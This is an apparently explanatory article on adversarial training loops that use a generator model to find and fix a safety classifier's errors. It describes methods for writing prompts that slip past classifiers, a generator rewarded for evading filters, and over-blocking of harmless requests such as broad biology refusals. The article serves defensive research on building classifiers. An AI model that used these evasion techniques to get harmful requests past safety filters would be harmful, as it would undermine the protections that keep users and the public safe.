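# Adversarial Training Loops for Safety Classifiers: Using a Generator Model to Find and Fix a Classifier's Errors

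## What the loop is and where it came from

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Research papers also call it a guardrail or guard model. Companies that offer chatbots built on large language models use these classifiers to check the prompt before the chatbot answers, the response before the user sees it, or both. If the classifier flags text as unsafe, the company can refuse the request or hand it to a less capable model.

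Every classifier makes errors, and people who want harmful answers look for them. An adversarial training loop is a method for finding those errors first. A separate language model, the generator, writes inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The developers add those inputs to the classifier's training data with the correct labels, retrain the classifier and repeat the process. Each cycle is called a round.

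### Two kinds of error, and how to count them

Most safety classifiers are small because they have to run on every message without slowing the conversation down. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, start from a language model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while chatbots can be hundreds of times larger. They replace the model's last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs the probability that a text is harmful.

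A false negative is an unsafe text that the classifier passes. The damage depends on what the chatbot can do, and ranges from an insult to help with a weapon. A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags. Each one does little damage, but most users are harmless, so the damage adds up.

In 2026, Anthropic had to weigh blocking harmless requests against missing harmful ones. It runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models, and a less capable model may answer most of the requests they block. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company expected many false positives among legitimate biologists and accepted them because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*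 that the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that a new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Comparing classifiers takes numbers. A classifier gives each text a score, and the developers choose a threshold above which a text counts as unsafe. Suppose that 1,000 prompts, 100 of them unsafe, produce this result:

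| | Classifier flags | Classifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe prompts | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of safe prompts that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

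2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays near the lower of the two. A classifier that flagged all 1,000 prompts would have perfect recall, a precision of 10% and an F1 of only 0.18.

Precision depends heavily on how common unsafe prompts are. If the same classifier is run on 10,000 prompts and only 100 are unsafe, it flags 80 unsafe prompts and 495 safe ones. Precision drops to 14%, although recall and the false positive rate are unchanged. Precision measured on a test set where a tenth or half of the prompts are unsafe is therefore a poor guide to what users will experience.

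F1 also depends on the threshold. Lowering it might catch 90 of the 100 unsafe prompts in the table but also flag 135 safe ones, and F1 would fall to 0.55. To compare classifiers without choosing one threshold, researchers plot precision against recall at every threshold and measure the area under the curve (AUPR), which is 1 for a perfect classifier. AUPR and F1 can move in opposite directions. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, a study from Apple, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) retrained a classifier on generated examples and tested it on ToxicChat, a collection of user prompts. F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.57 while AUPR rose from 0.74 to 0.78. A plausible explanation is that the retrained classifier ranked prompts better but needed a different threshold.

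### One round, step by step

Suppose a school trains a classifier to flag requests for help with theft. In the training data, the word "steal" appeared almost only in unsafe prompts, so the classifier learned to rely on that word.

The developers begin with three seed examples, texts whose labels they have checked. "How do I steal a bicycle from outside the library?" is unsafe. "Which lock should I buy for my bicycle?" and "How can I run the bases faster in baseball?" are safe. The generator rewrites each seed two or three times. Each rewrite inherits its seed's label, and the developers compare this inherited label with the classifier's output.

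| Rewrite | Inherited label | Classifier's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What's the easiest way to steal a bike parked by the library? | Unsafe | Unsafe | Correct, leave out |
| A stranger leaves a bicycle by the library. I want it to be mine tonight and I'm not paying. | Unsafe | Safe | Error, add as unsafe |
| How do I ask a stranger at the library to sell me their bicycle? | Unsafe | Safe | Apparent error, but the label is wrong |
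| What lock suits a heavy city bike? | Safe | Safe | Correct, leave out |
| Thieves steal a bike on my street every week. Which lock would stop them? | Safe | Unsafe | Error, add as safe |
| How do I get from first to second base more quickly? | Safe | Safe | Correct, leave out |
| When is the best moment to steal second base? | Safe | Unsafe | Error, add as safe |

The classifier's output disagrees with the inherited label on four rewrites. Three are hard examples, meaning inputs that the current classifier gets wrong. The fourth, the offer to buy the bicycle, is a case of label drift. The generator made the request harmless while rewriting it, so the classifier was right to pass it. The developers should discard this example, add the other three to the training data, and retrain the classifier. The training data then includes two safe prompts with the word "steal" and an unsafe one without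 it, so the old shortcut of relying on that word no longer fits the data.

The generator can learn from the same results. Deng and colleagues train it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and dispreferred outputs. The preferred outputs are rewrites that the classifier got wrong, and the dispreferred ones are rewrites that it got right. If the classifier missed the offer to buy the bicycle, the generator's next batch will contain more rewrites like it.

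Published systems follow this outline with variations. Deng and colleagues give the generator different instructions for safe and unsafe seeds, to help it preserve the label. They add only misclassified rewrites to the training data and retrain the classifier from scratch each time. *CHILLGuard* (2026), a classifier for Chinese, starts with an untrained generator. Its developers train a first classifier on the seed data, have the generator write one batch, and retrain the classifier on the seed data and that batch. They then train the generator and add its new output to the data for the final classifier.

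Developers hope the loop will make classifiers more robust to deliberate evasion, such as the request that avoids the word "steal", and help them generalise to unusual inputs that aren't meant to evade them, such as the baseball question. Deng and colleagues note that even in English, training sets contain few safe texts about sensitive subjects, so classifiers rely on shortcuts. This leads to over-blocking, where classifiers flag harmless requests that look like harmful ones. In other languages, labelled data of any kind is scarce, and a generator that writes those languages can supply some.

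An improvement on one front can come at the expense of the other. The earliest experiments on text already ran into this.

### From counterfeit images to hostile prompts

Training two models against each other became famous with generative adversarial networks. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained one network, the generator, to turn random noise into images, and another, the discriminator, to estimate the probability that an image came from the real dataset. They compared the pair to counterfeiters and police, whose competition improves both sides until the forgeries are indistinguishable from the real thing.

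Later that year, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered pictures of handwritten digits by shifting each pixel slightly in the direction that most increased an image classifier's error. A network with normal training misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. After training on clean and altered images in equal weight, the error rate fell to 17.9% on altered digits and from 0.94% to 0.84% on clean ones. Networks trained on random pixel changes still misclassified between 86% and 90% of the altered digits, so most of the benefit came from choosing changes that increased the current network's error.

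The altered images in this work did not need new labels, because a faint change to the pixels does not turn a 3 into a 7. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) later generalized the method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, training the classifier on the alteration of each image that most increases its loss, within a small fixed range.

Text has no equivalent of that range. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, point out that a small edit to a sentence can change its meaning greatly, and that a person will notice the change when a weak model will not. They had crowdworkers attack a classifier by writing messages that the workers considered offensive but the classifier passed as safe. The researchers collected 1,000 such messages, retrained the classifier, and in the next round asked workers to get past both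 the original and the newest version. Over three rounds, the workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 to 1.6. Profanity appeared in about 18% of offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat, but in 1.2% of third-round messages, which used negation much more often.

In the most important test of the method, Dinan and colleagues also trained a second classifier on just as many offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat. On held-back attacks from all three rounds, its F1 was 41.8%, while the adversarially trained classifier reached 67.6%. On the original test set of Wikipedia comments, the adversarially trained classifier's recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but its precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. Roughly 29% of its flags were now wrong, twice the earlier share. The comparison classifier lost only three points of precision, although its new safe examples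 came from the same friendly small talk, so the attacks themselves seem to have caused the larger drop. Workers had searched only for offensive messages that the classifier missed, never for harmless messages that it flagged, which probably explains the increase in wrong flags.

The robustness was also narrow. When workers could place their message inside a conversation, where a sentence that is harmless on its own can be cruel as a reply, their average score against the final classifier went back up to 2.89. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later used human attackers in a similar project.

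Human attackers are slow and expensive, and three rounds had yielded 3,000 messages. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) instead used a language model, which generated half a million questions for a chatbot. A classifier judged the chatbot's replies and found 18,444 of them offensive, or 3.7%. The researchers then trained the question-writing model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, and the rate of offensive replies rose above 40%. By then 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the generator was repeating one question that had worked. This experiment tested the chatbot and used the classifier only to judge its replies.

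*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) used the language model GPT-3 to target a toxicity classifier. GPT-3 wrote statements about minority groups, and at each word a search procedure gave equal weight to GPT-3's probabilities and the classifier's score. When the prompt contained toxic examples, the procedure favoured wording that the classifier scored as benign, and when the prompt contained benign examples, it favoured wording that scored as toxic. It therefore looked for both toxic statements that the classifier missed and benign statements that it wrongly flagged, which Dinan's crowdworkers had not done.

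Training on the resulting dataset, which also included statements from ordinary sampling, improved two existing classifiers on three collections of human-written text. This is evidence that the training generalises beyond machine-written statements. The adversarial search's contribution is less clear. With equal amounts of data, HateBERT, the classifier under attack, did worse on two of the three collections after training on the adversarial statements than after training on ordinary samples. The other classifier did slightly better on all three after training on the adversarial statements.

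The adversarial search also made the labels less accurate. The generator can easily get a benign score from the classifier by writing a statement that is actually benign, even when it was meant to write a toxic one. In a check of 125 prompts, human raters agreed that 67.7% of the statements meant to be toxic were toxic when GPT-3 wrote without the search, compared with 40.3% with the search.

*ToxiGen* made a single pass and did not retrain the generator. Deng and colleagues, Ilin and colleagues, and *CHILLGuard* feed the classifier's errors back into both the generator and the classifier.

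### Why it is not a generative adversarial network

Ilin and colleagues cite generative adversarial networks as the inspiration for their design, and the resemblance is plain enough. But the discriminator in such a network judges where a sample came from. For a given sample x, the best possible discriminator outputs

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p(x) is the probability density of x in the real data and q(x) is its density in the generator's output. When the generator imitates the data perfectly, p and q are equal and D is ½ everywhere. At that point the discriminator has nothing left to contribute, and the generator is what the researchers wanted. In the safety loop the classifier is the product. It has to judge whether a text is harmful, whoever or whatever wrote it, and one that answered ½ to everything would be useless as a filter.

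Labels are also less reliable than in a generative adversarial network, where everything the generator produces is machine-made and the label "machine-made" is therefore always true. The label "unsafe" depends on what a text means, so a rewrite can make it false. The generator's reward does not depend on whether the label is still true. In the formulation of Deng and colleagues, the reward is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the inherited label. If a rewrite inherits the label "unsafe" and the classifier gives it a 5% probability of being unsafe, the reward is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. At 95%, the reward is about 0.05. The veiled request for a stranger's bicycle and the honest offer to buy it would both receive 3.0 if the classifier gave each a 5% probability, even though the offer is safe. When retraining at first brought disappointing gains, Ilin and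 colleagues read the generated data and found unsafe texts labeled safe and safe texts labeled unsafe.

The loop can also accidentally become more like a generative adversarial network. If most of the machine-written text in the training set is labelled "unsafe", a classifier can do well in training by recognising machine-written text while learning little about harm.

### Loops that train the chatbot instead

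Several well-known projects use a similar cycle to change the chatbot's own behaviour. In *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025), an attacking model writes prompts, a chat model answers them, and Llama Guard 2, an existing safety classifier that stays unchanged throughout, judges the answers. The attacker and the chat model then both train on the verdicts. After three rounds, the share of test prompts that drew a harmful answer had dropped from 62.2% to 7.0%. *Purple-teaming LLMs with Adversarial Defender Training* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called PAD that comes closer to classifier training, because the chat model learns to judge and explain the safety of responses, but it learns this from a separate judge model. In *MAGIC*, an attacker rewrites harmful queries and the chat model learns to refuse them. A loop that relies on an outside judge also trains on the judge's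 mistakes. If Llama Guard 2 passes a harmful answer, *SEAS* treats it as a good example to train on.

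## Preparing the seed data and the first classifier

Before the first round, the developers need a written definition of "unsafe", a set of labelled examples, a first classifier, and a generator that will write harmful text on request. Mistakes at this stage carry over into later rounds, because every rewrite takes its label from a seed example and the generator learns from the first classifier's errors.

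### Deciding what counts as unsafe

A harm taxonomy is a list of the kinds of content that the classifier should flag. Deng and colleagues use 12 categories, including violent crimes, hate and privacy. *CHILLGuard* has 31, which its developers drew from Chinese regulations. One includes damage to the national image, and another covers answers that contain no serious errors but fail to help the user. Most classifiers built elsewhere would not flag such texts, which would be correct under their own developers' rules. The developers of *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), another safety classifier, state that their taxonomy encodes one deployment policy and is not a general definition of harm.

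Some developers base their categories on a public standard so that others can compare results. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) maps its seven categories to the hazard list of MLCommons, an industry consortium. Its developers merged hazards for which they found too little public data, such as weapons, which they combined with violence. They kept self-harm separate and accept that it has little training data.

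Fine-grained categories matter more when a model writes the data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) points out that a generator given a broad instruction keeps writing about a few typical cases. Asked for "requests for help with theft", it might write about shoplifting and burglary but never about bicycle theft or tampering with electricity meters. A loop that rewrites seeds also depends on how many seeds each category has. The training data for *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* has 7,621 examples of cybercrime but only 31 of Nazi propaganda.

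The safe class needs as much planning as the harmful class. *Opir* (2026), a classifier whose taxonomy has 854 labels at its finest level, has categories for harmless texts on sensitive subjects, such as harm prevention and defensive cybersecurity. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses two groups of safe prompts. One group resembles harmful prompts and differs only in intent, like the question about which lock would stop bicycle thieves, and the other consists of everyday requests. Everyday requests alone would not be enough. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that if all the safe examples are about unrelated subjects, the classifier can get them right by topic alone, without judging intent.

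### Three seed sets

Deng and colleagues built the largest of the three seed sets, about 2.06 million examples, by combining public datasets. The examples are 81.4% English, 8.9% French, 5.2% Spanish and 4.5% German. Much of the work was deciding how to interpret the existing labels. In one source, BeaverTails, three annotators judge each question and answer as a pair, but the researchers also needed labels for the questions alone. They counted a question as unsafe if any of its labels was "unsafe", so a harmless question that once drew a harmful answer could be labelled unsafe. They counted an answer as unsafe only if all its labels were "unsafe".

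Another source contained Reddit posts marked "suicidal" or "non-suicidal". The researchers discarded the non-suicidal posts, since these could still be harmful in other ways. Among the suicidal posts, they reduced the number containing "kill" or "suicide" so the classifier would not rely on those words. They also added safe questions about medicine and law, and 150,000 random examples from a large collection of chatbot conversations to represent everyday use. They labeled all of these as safe, so any harmful request in the sample was mislabeled.

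Several of these sources contributed examples of only one class, which gives the classifier another possible shortcut. If every text in a medical dataset is safe and begins with "Q:", the classifier can learn that "Q:" means safe. The researchers removed that marker, but a dataset's typical length, tone and spelling are harder to remove.

The imbalance between languages hurt the classifier's performance. In a test with only seed data, adding French examples to the English ones raised F1 on French text from 51.3 to 65.2. It also raised F1 by 7.4 points on Spanish and 12.9 on German, neither of which was in the training data yet.

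Ilin and colleagues relied more on generated text. Experts defined risk categories, and people wrote seed examples for each, paying particular attention to borderline cases. A language model then expanded the set in stages. Given "theft", for instance, it would list related concepts, put each one in a sentence a user might type, and vary the tone. The team also had models paraphrase and extend prompts from public datasets, which produced a million queries, half of them safe. However, they used cleaned versions of three public datasets, ToxicChat, WildGuard and SALAD-Bench, for the classifier that entered the adversarial loop.

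*CHILLGuard* has a training set of 405,007 examples, about two thirds of them safe. About 70% of the examples came from two existing datasets, PolyGuard and OpenGuardrails. Its developers also used keywords for each harm category to collect about 480,000 posts from Quora, X and Weibo, and had a model turn a selection into user prompts. They obtained another 46,742 real prompts from institutions that run chatbots, but used most of them only as material for rewriting. The training set contains 2,513 original user prompts.

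### Labels by vote

A prompt written for a harmful category may not be harmful, so *CHILLGuard* used four language models to vote on whether each collected or generated text was safe or unsafe. The majority vote set the label, and a fifth, larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, broke ties. DeepSeek also assigned the harm category. *CHILLGuard* describes the imported 70% as relabelled too, but does not specify whether the same models voted on it.

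Voting helps most when the judges make different mistakes. If five models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, their vote would be right 94% of the time. Language models learn from overlapping text and often share errors, so the real benefit is probably smaller. To check the vote's accuracy, the developers had three trained annotators label 1,000 prompts. The annotators agreed closely with one another, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.888 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The models' vote matched the human consensus on 86.4% of the prompts.

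If that rate held for the whole training set, about 55,000 labels would differ from what people would have chosen. Most of the disagreements in the sample were over obscure borderline cases that depended on context. An adversarial loop is meant to teach the classifier these cases, so it depends most on the labels that are least reliable.

A cheaper arrangement is to have people decide whether each text is safe and use a model only to add detail. *GLiGuard* (2026) took human safe and unsafe labels from WildGuard's training data, then used GPT-4.1 to assign each unsafe text to one of 14 harm categories. GPT-4.1 also assigned each unsafe prompt to one of 11 jailbreak strategies, which are ways of getting around a chatbot's safety training. A mistake by GPT-4.1 can therefore put a text in the wrong category but cannot change whether it is labelled safe or unsafe. This works only for texts that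 people have already labelled.

### Finding wrong labels by their loss

Ilin and colleagues looked for bad examples by training a classifier on the data and checking its loss on each example. The loss is high when the classifier gives the example's label a low probability. If thousands of requests for help with theft are labeled "unsafe" and one is labeled "safe", the classifier will learn the common pattern and keep a high loss on the exception. Choosing a cut-off is difficult because the losses don't form clear groups in ordinary training.

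Their remedy is to change what the classifier minimises during cleaning. For each example n, the objective is

J = L(n) − H

where L(n) is the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the example's label. H is an entropy computed over the examples in a batch:

H = −Σ p(n) log p(n)

The researchers do not define p(n), but it is most naturally read as example n's share of the batch's total loss. On that reading, four examples with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.0 have an entropy of 0.40 (using natural logarithms), while four equal losses have the maximum entropy of 1.39. Subtracting H therefore discourages the classifier from pushing most losses almost to zero while a few stay large.

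The cleaning then takes three steps:

1. Train the classifier with this objective until the loss stops falling.
2. Plot a histogram of the losses. The researchers expect three bell-shaped groups: one for safe examples, one for unsafe examples, and one with higher losses for anomalies.
3. Fit three Gaussian curves to the histogram, and remove the examples that belong to the curve with the highest mean.

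The researchers expect bell shapes because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given mean and variance. This does not guarantee three separate groups, but the evidence for them is a histogram of WildGuard's training data, in which the third group is clearly separate from the other two.

A high loss also doesn't prove that a label is wrong. The question about stealing second base would have a high loss in a classifier that relies on the word "steal", even though its label is correct. Cleaning can remove rare but valuable examples along with the mistakes.

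The table shows the results of cleaning and of a separate experiment in which Ilin and colleagues added generated examples. The OpenAI column refers to a moderation dataset that OpenAI published.

| Training data | ToxicChat F1 | ToxicChat AUPR | WildGuard F1 | WildGuard AUPR | OpenAI F1 | OpenAI AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.492 | 0.442 | 0.829 | 0.899 | 0.632 | 0.702 |
| Original, cleaned | 0.589 | 0.434 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.648 | 0.694 |
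| 100,000 generated examples added | 0.589 | 0.666 | 0.776 | 0.862 | 0.627 | 0.697 |
| 200,000 added | 0.581 | 0.644 | 0.813 | 0.894 | 0.650 | 0.737 |
| 500,000 added | 0.560 | 0.656 | 0.796 | 0.875 | 0.661 | 0.743 |
| 1,000,000 added | 0.554 | 0.565 | 0.855 | 0.890 | 0.647 | 0.746 |

Cleaning raised F1 on all three test sets, with the largest gain on ToxicChat. AUPR rose on WildGuard and fell on the other two, but the drops were small enough to be chance. On ToxicChat, the classifier trained on cleaned data therefore made better decisions at its threshold but was no better at ranking prompts from safe to unsafe.

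On a fourth test set, HarmBench, F1 rose from 0.846 to 0.988. HarmBench contains only unsafe prompts, so precision is always perfect and F1 depends only on recall, which rose from about 73% to 98%. A classifier that flagged every prompt would score 1.0, so this result doesn't show whether the classifier got better at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones or just became more likely to flag any prompt.

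### More examples, little more accuracy

The first 100,000 generated examples raised AUPR on ToxicChat by more than 0.2, but the next 900,000 lowered both F1 and AUPR there. On WildGuard, the first batch lowered F1 by five points, and F1 rose above its starting level only with the full million. On the OpenAI set, AUPR fell slightly with the first batch and then rose with each larger one. Overall, using ten times as much data was about as likely to lower a score as to raise it.

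Filtering the generated examples improved the classifier far more. Ilin and colleagues used a small model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the generated examples with real ones from ToxicChat's validation data. They kept those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.60, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Training on this smaller set gave an F1 of 0.77 and an AUPR of 0.79 on ToxicChat, compared with 0.55 and 0.56 for the million unfiltered examples. The team's classifier reached an F1 of 0.57 when trained on examples from the fine-tuned generator.

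The comparison somewhat overstates the filter's benefit, because the filter selected texts that resemble ToxicChat and the test also used ToxicChat. The researchers give no results for the filtered set on other benchmarks. Still, a team that hasn't filtered its seed data may gain more from filtering it than from running an adversarial training loop.

### Training the first classifier

A larger first classifier is not always better. Ilin and colleagues compared models with 300 million and 7 billion parameters, and the smaller one scored higher on both test sets, with an F1 of 0.79 against 0.74 on WildGuard. Trained on seed data alone, *CHILLGuard* reached an F1 of 63.8 with 1.7 billion parameters, 79.9 with 4 billion and 78.9 with 8 billion on the project's own test set. The smallest model therefore had the most room to improve in later rounds.

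Ilin and colleagues recommend training the first classifier for at least three passes over the data, since a generator can beat an undertrained classifier with trivial examples.

Even a well-trained first classifier can be confidently wrong. When Deng and colleagues examined their seed-only classifier's errors on French text, the unsafe texts it missed mostly had a predicted probability of harm near 0, and the safe texts it flagged had one near 1. Developers who checked only scores near the threshold would miss most of these errors. Finding them requires examples with known labels, which the generator is supposed to supply.

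### A generator that does not refuse

Most chat models have had safety training and will often refuse to write a harmful request. In the loop, a refusal does more damage than a missing example. Suppose the generator receives an unsafe seed about stealing a bicycle and replies, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." The reply inherits the seed's "unsafe" label, so when the classifier correctly judges it safe, the loop counts an error. Unless someone catches the wrong label, the apology goes into the training data as an unsafe text and the generator earns a reward for refusing.

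Developers can filter out replies that contain typical refusal phrases, but that does not replace the missing examples. A model is likely to refuse most often on the most serious subjects, so the data has the fewest examples where a missed prompt would do the most harm.

All three projects therefore chose generators from the Dolphin family, open-weight models whose developers describe them as uncensored. Ilin and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter version in the loop, and the other two teams used 8-billion-parameter versions. When expanding their initial data, Ilin and colleagues used uncensored models to write the unsafe queries and ordinary censored models to write the safe ones. This avoids refusals, but because the two classes come from different models, a classifier might learn to tell the models apart.

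Ming and colleagues, who run a loop for the security company Sangfor, instead divide the writing among GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1, partly for variety and partly because a single model refuses too many requests of certain kinds. Stronger models may write more convincing text, but developers who can only use a model through a company's API usually cannot train it on the classifier's errors as freely as a model whose weights they have.

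The loop trains an uncensored model, which anyone can download, to get harmful requests past a particular classifier, and it produces a list of prompts that succeeded. The trained model and the list are more sensitive than the original model because an attacker could use them against the classifier until retraining has fixed the errors they exploit. Developers therefore have reason to restrict access to both and to keep the generator separate from any service the public can reach.

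Real prompts and social media posts in the seed data can also identify people. *CHILLGuard* reports removing names, phone numbers and addresses. It acknowledges that others could misuse its adversarial prompts, and describes a plan to release the data under a licence that forbids harmful and commercial use. The licence would keep law-abiding companies from building the data into their products, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from misusing a downloaded copy.

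## Training the generator to find the classifier's errors

An uncensored model will write harmful requests on demand, but a trained classifier flags most of them. To find more errors, developers can improve the generator's instructions, fine-tune it on difficult examples, or reward it for each error it causes. Stronger optimization tends to produce more errors per batch, but it also makes the generator more likely to repeat itself or write meaningless text.

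### Prompting an untrained generator

In its first round, *CHILLGuard* uses a generator that hasn't been trained for the task. The generator writes four new texts for each seed and is instructed to match the seed's intent, tone and approximate length. The classifier's errors don't influence what it writes.

Even so, adding this batch to the training data raised the F1 of the smallest classifier (1.7 billion parameters) from 63.8 to 77.4 on the project's own test set. The two larger classifiers each gained just over 5.5 points. The developers did not try adding an equal amount of ordinary text instead, so some of the gain may come from simply having more data.

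*DuoGuard* (Deng, Yang et al., 2025) also takes its first batch from an untrained generator and begins DPO afterwards. In both projects, any improvement in the first round therefore comes from prompting and the choice of examples, and generator training can add to it only in later rounds.

### Fine-tuning on hard examples

A prompted generator mostly produces typical wording, which the classifier has probably seen before. Ilin and colleagues move it towards less typical text by fine-tuning it on examples that their small classifier finds difficult. They measure difficulty by the classifier's loss, as in their data cleaning, and select examples in three steps:

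1. Train the classifier and compute its loss on every training example.
2. Discard the 20% of examples with the highest loss, since many of these are probably outliers or labelling mistakes.
3. From the rest, keep the examples whose loss is above average.

Suppose ten examples have losses of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 2.5 and 4.0. The second step removes the last two. The remaining eight have an average loss of 0.18, so the third step keeps the examples at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. (If the average included the two discarded examples, it would be 0.80 and nothing would qualify.)

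The classifier got all three of the selected examples right. At a threshold of 0.5, an error has a loss above ln 2, or about 0.69, so every error has a higher loss than every correct answer. If the classifier is wrong on fewer than 20% of its training examples, the second step removes all its errors. The generator then learns from borderline cases, which the classifier got right with little confidence. Removing the errors protects the generator from wrong labels, but also keeps it from learning from the confident mistakes an attacker would most like to find. Ilin and colleagues chose 20% as a rule of thumb and suggest that further experiments could refine it.

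The fine-tuned generator writes new queries rather than rewriting seeds. It receives one fixed instruction to write an unsafe query and another to write a safe one, and the instruction determines the label. The researchers generated 10,000 texts this way and trained the classifier on them. On ToxicChat, AUPR rose while F1 fell. F1 rose on the other three test sets: from 0.595 to 0.615 on OpenAI's moderation data, from 0.818 to 0.848 on WildGuard and from 0.839 to 0.874 on HarmBench. The researchers did not compare these results with training on 10,000 texts from the same model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much the hard examples contributed.

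Fine-tuning of this kind teaches the generator to imitate existing difficult texts, but it doesn't check whether the generator's new texts are also difficult. Adding that check to training requires a reward based on the classifier's response to those texts.

### Deriving the reward

Let x be a rewrite, y its true label and p(y|x) the probability that the classifier gives to that label. Developers train the classifier by minimising its average loss, −ln p(y|x). The generator should do the opposite and find texts on which this loss is high, so its reward is the same quantity:

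r(x) = −ln p(y|x)

In practice, y is the inherited label, which may be false.

If the classifier gives one rewrite of an unsafe seed a 0.9 probability of being unsafe and another a 0.2 probability, their rewards are −ln 0.9 = 0.105 and −ln 0.2 = 1.609. A rewrite with a probability of exactly 0.5 would receive 0.693, and any rewrite with a higher reward counts as a classifier error. The reward has no upper limit. A probability of 0.001 gives a reward of 6.9, so the classifier's most confident mistakes receive the highest rewards. The seed-only classifier that Deng and colleagues examined made many confident mistakes.

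To turn rewards into preferences, Deng and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed to rank competitors from the results of paired contests. It gives the probability that one output is preferred to another as

P = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

The rewards for the two rewrites differ by 1.504, so the second is preferred with a probability of 0.82. Because the rewards are logarithms of the classifier's probabilities, the formula simplifies to a ratio of those probabilities, 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82.

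### Learning from pairs with DPO

DPO trains the generator directly on such preferences. Write g(x) for the probability that the generator produces x, and g₀(x) for the same probability under the starting model. For a preferred rewrite w and a dispreferred rewrite l of the same seed, DPO minimises

−ln σ( β ln[g(w)/g₀(w)] − β ln[g(l)/g₀(l)] )

The loss falls when w becomes more likely than it was under the starting model and l becomes less likely. The coefficient β sets how much these probabilities must shift to satisfy a given preference, and a small β requires a large shift.

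Deng and colleagues have the generator write eight rewrites of each seed. They check whether the classifier got each rewrite wrong and whether a harm rating from the untrained generator agrees with the seed's label. A rewrite that meets both conditions is the preferred output. It is normally paired with a rewrite that the classifier got right and whose rating agrees with the label. If there is none, they pair it with one that the classifier got wrong but whose rating disagrees with the label, which discourages the generator from changing the label. Seeds without a preferred rewrite produce no pair.

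The number of rewrites per seed matters because each pair needs at least one classifier error. Suppose the classifier has a 5% chance of getting each rewrite wrong, independently of the others. With four rewrites per seed, as in *CHILLGuard*, about 19% of seeds will have at least one error among their rewrites. With eight, about 34% will. As the classifier improves, fewer seeds yield pairs, so developers have to generate more text to get the same amount of training data for the generator.

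*CHILLGuard* builds its pairs slightly differently, using the untrained generator to rate each rewrite's quality from 1 to 5. In the best pairs, both rewrites are high quality, and the one the classifier got wrong is preferred to the one it got right. If a seed has no misclassified high-quality rewrite, a misclassified low-quality one can still be preferred to a high-quality one that the classifier got right. The generator can therefore learn from poor text if the classifier gets it wrong.

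Both projects always rank an error above a correct answer instead of using the 0.82 from the formula. If they used it, a pair with that probability would appear in reverse order 18% of the time, and the generator could learn how strong the preference is. Instead, they treat the preference for a rewrite with a probability of 0.49 over one with 0.51 the same as the preference for 0.01 over 0.99.

This also weakens β. If w always beats l, no finite shift fully satisfies the preference, so the loss keeps falling as the generator moves away from its starting model, and the developers have to stop that drift by other means. Deng and colleagues train for a single pass over the pairs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and *CHILLGuard* also uses a single pass, at 2 × 10⁻⁷.

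### What the KL penalty does to variety

Reinforcement learning methods usually limit the generator's movement through a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here the average of ln[g(x)/g₀(x)] over the texts that the generator writes. The generator then maximises its average reward minus β times this divergence:

Σ g(x) r(x) − β Σ g(x) ln[g(x)/g₀(x)]

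The best possible generator has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few steps. The probabilities g(x) must add up to 1, so add a term λ(Σ g(x) − 1), where λ is a constant that enforces this. Setting the derivative with respect to each g(x) to zero gives

r(x) − β( ln[g(x)/g₀(x)] + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for ln g(x) gives ln g₀(x) + r(x)/β plus a constant that is the same for every text. Therefore

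g(x) ∝ g₀(x) · exp( r(x)/β )

The best generator gives each text a probability proportional to the starting model's probability times an exponential function of the reward. Deng and colleagues show in their appendix that DPO has the same optimum when the pairs follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities.

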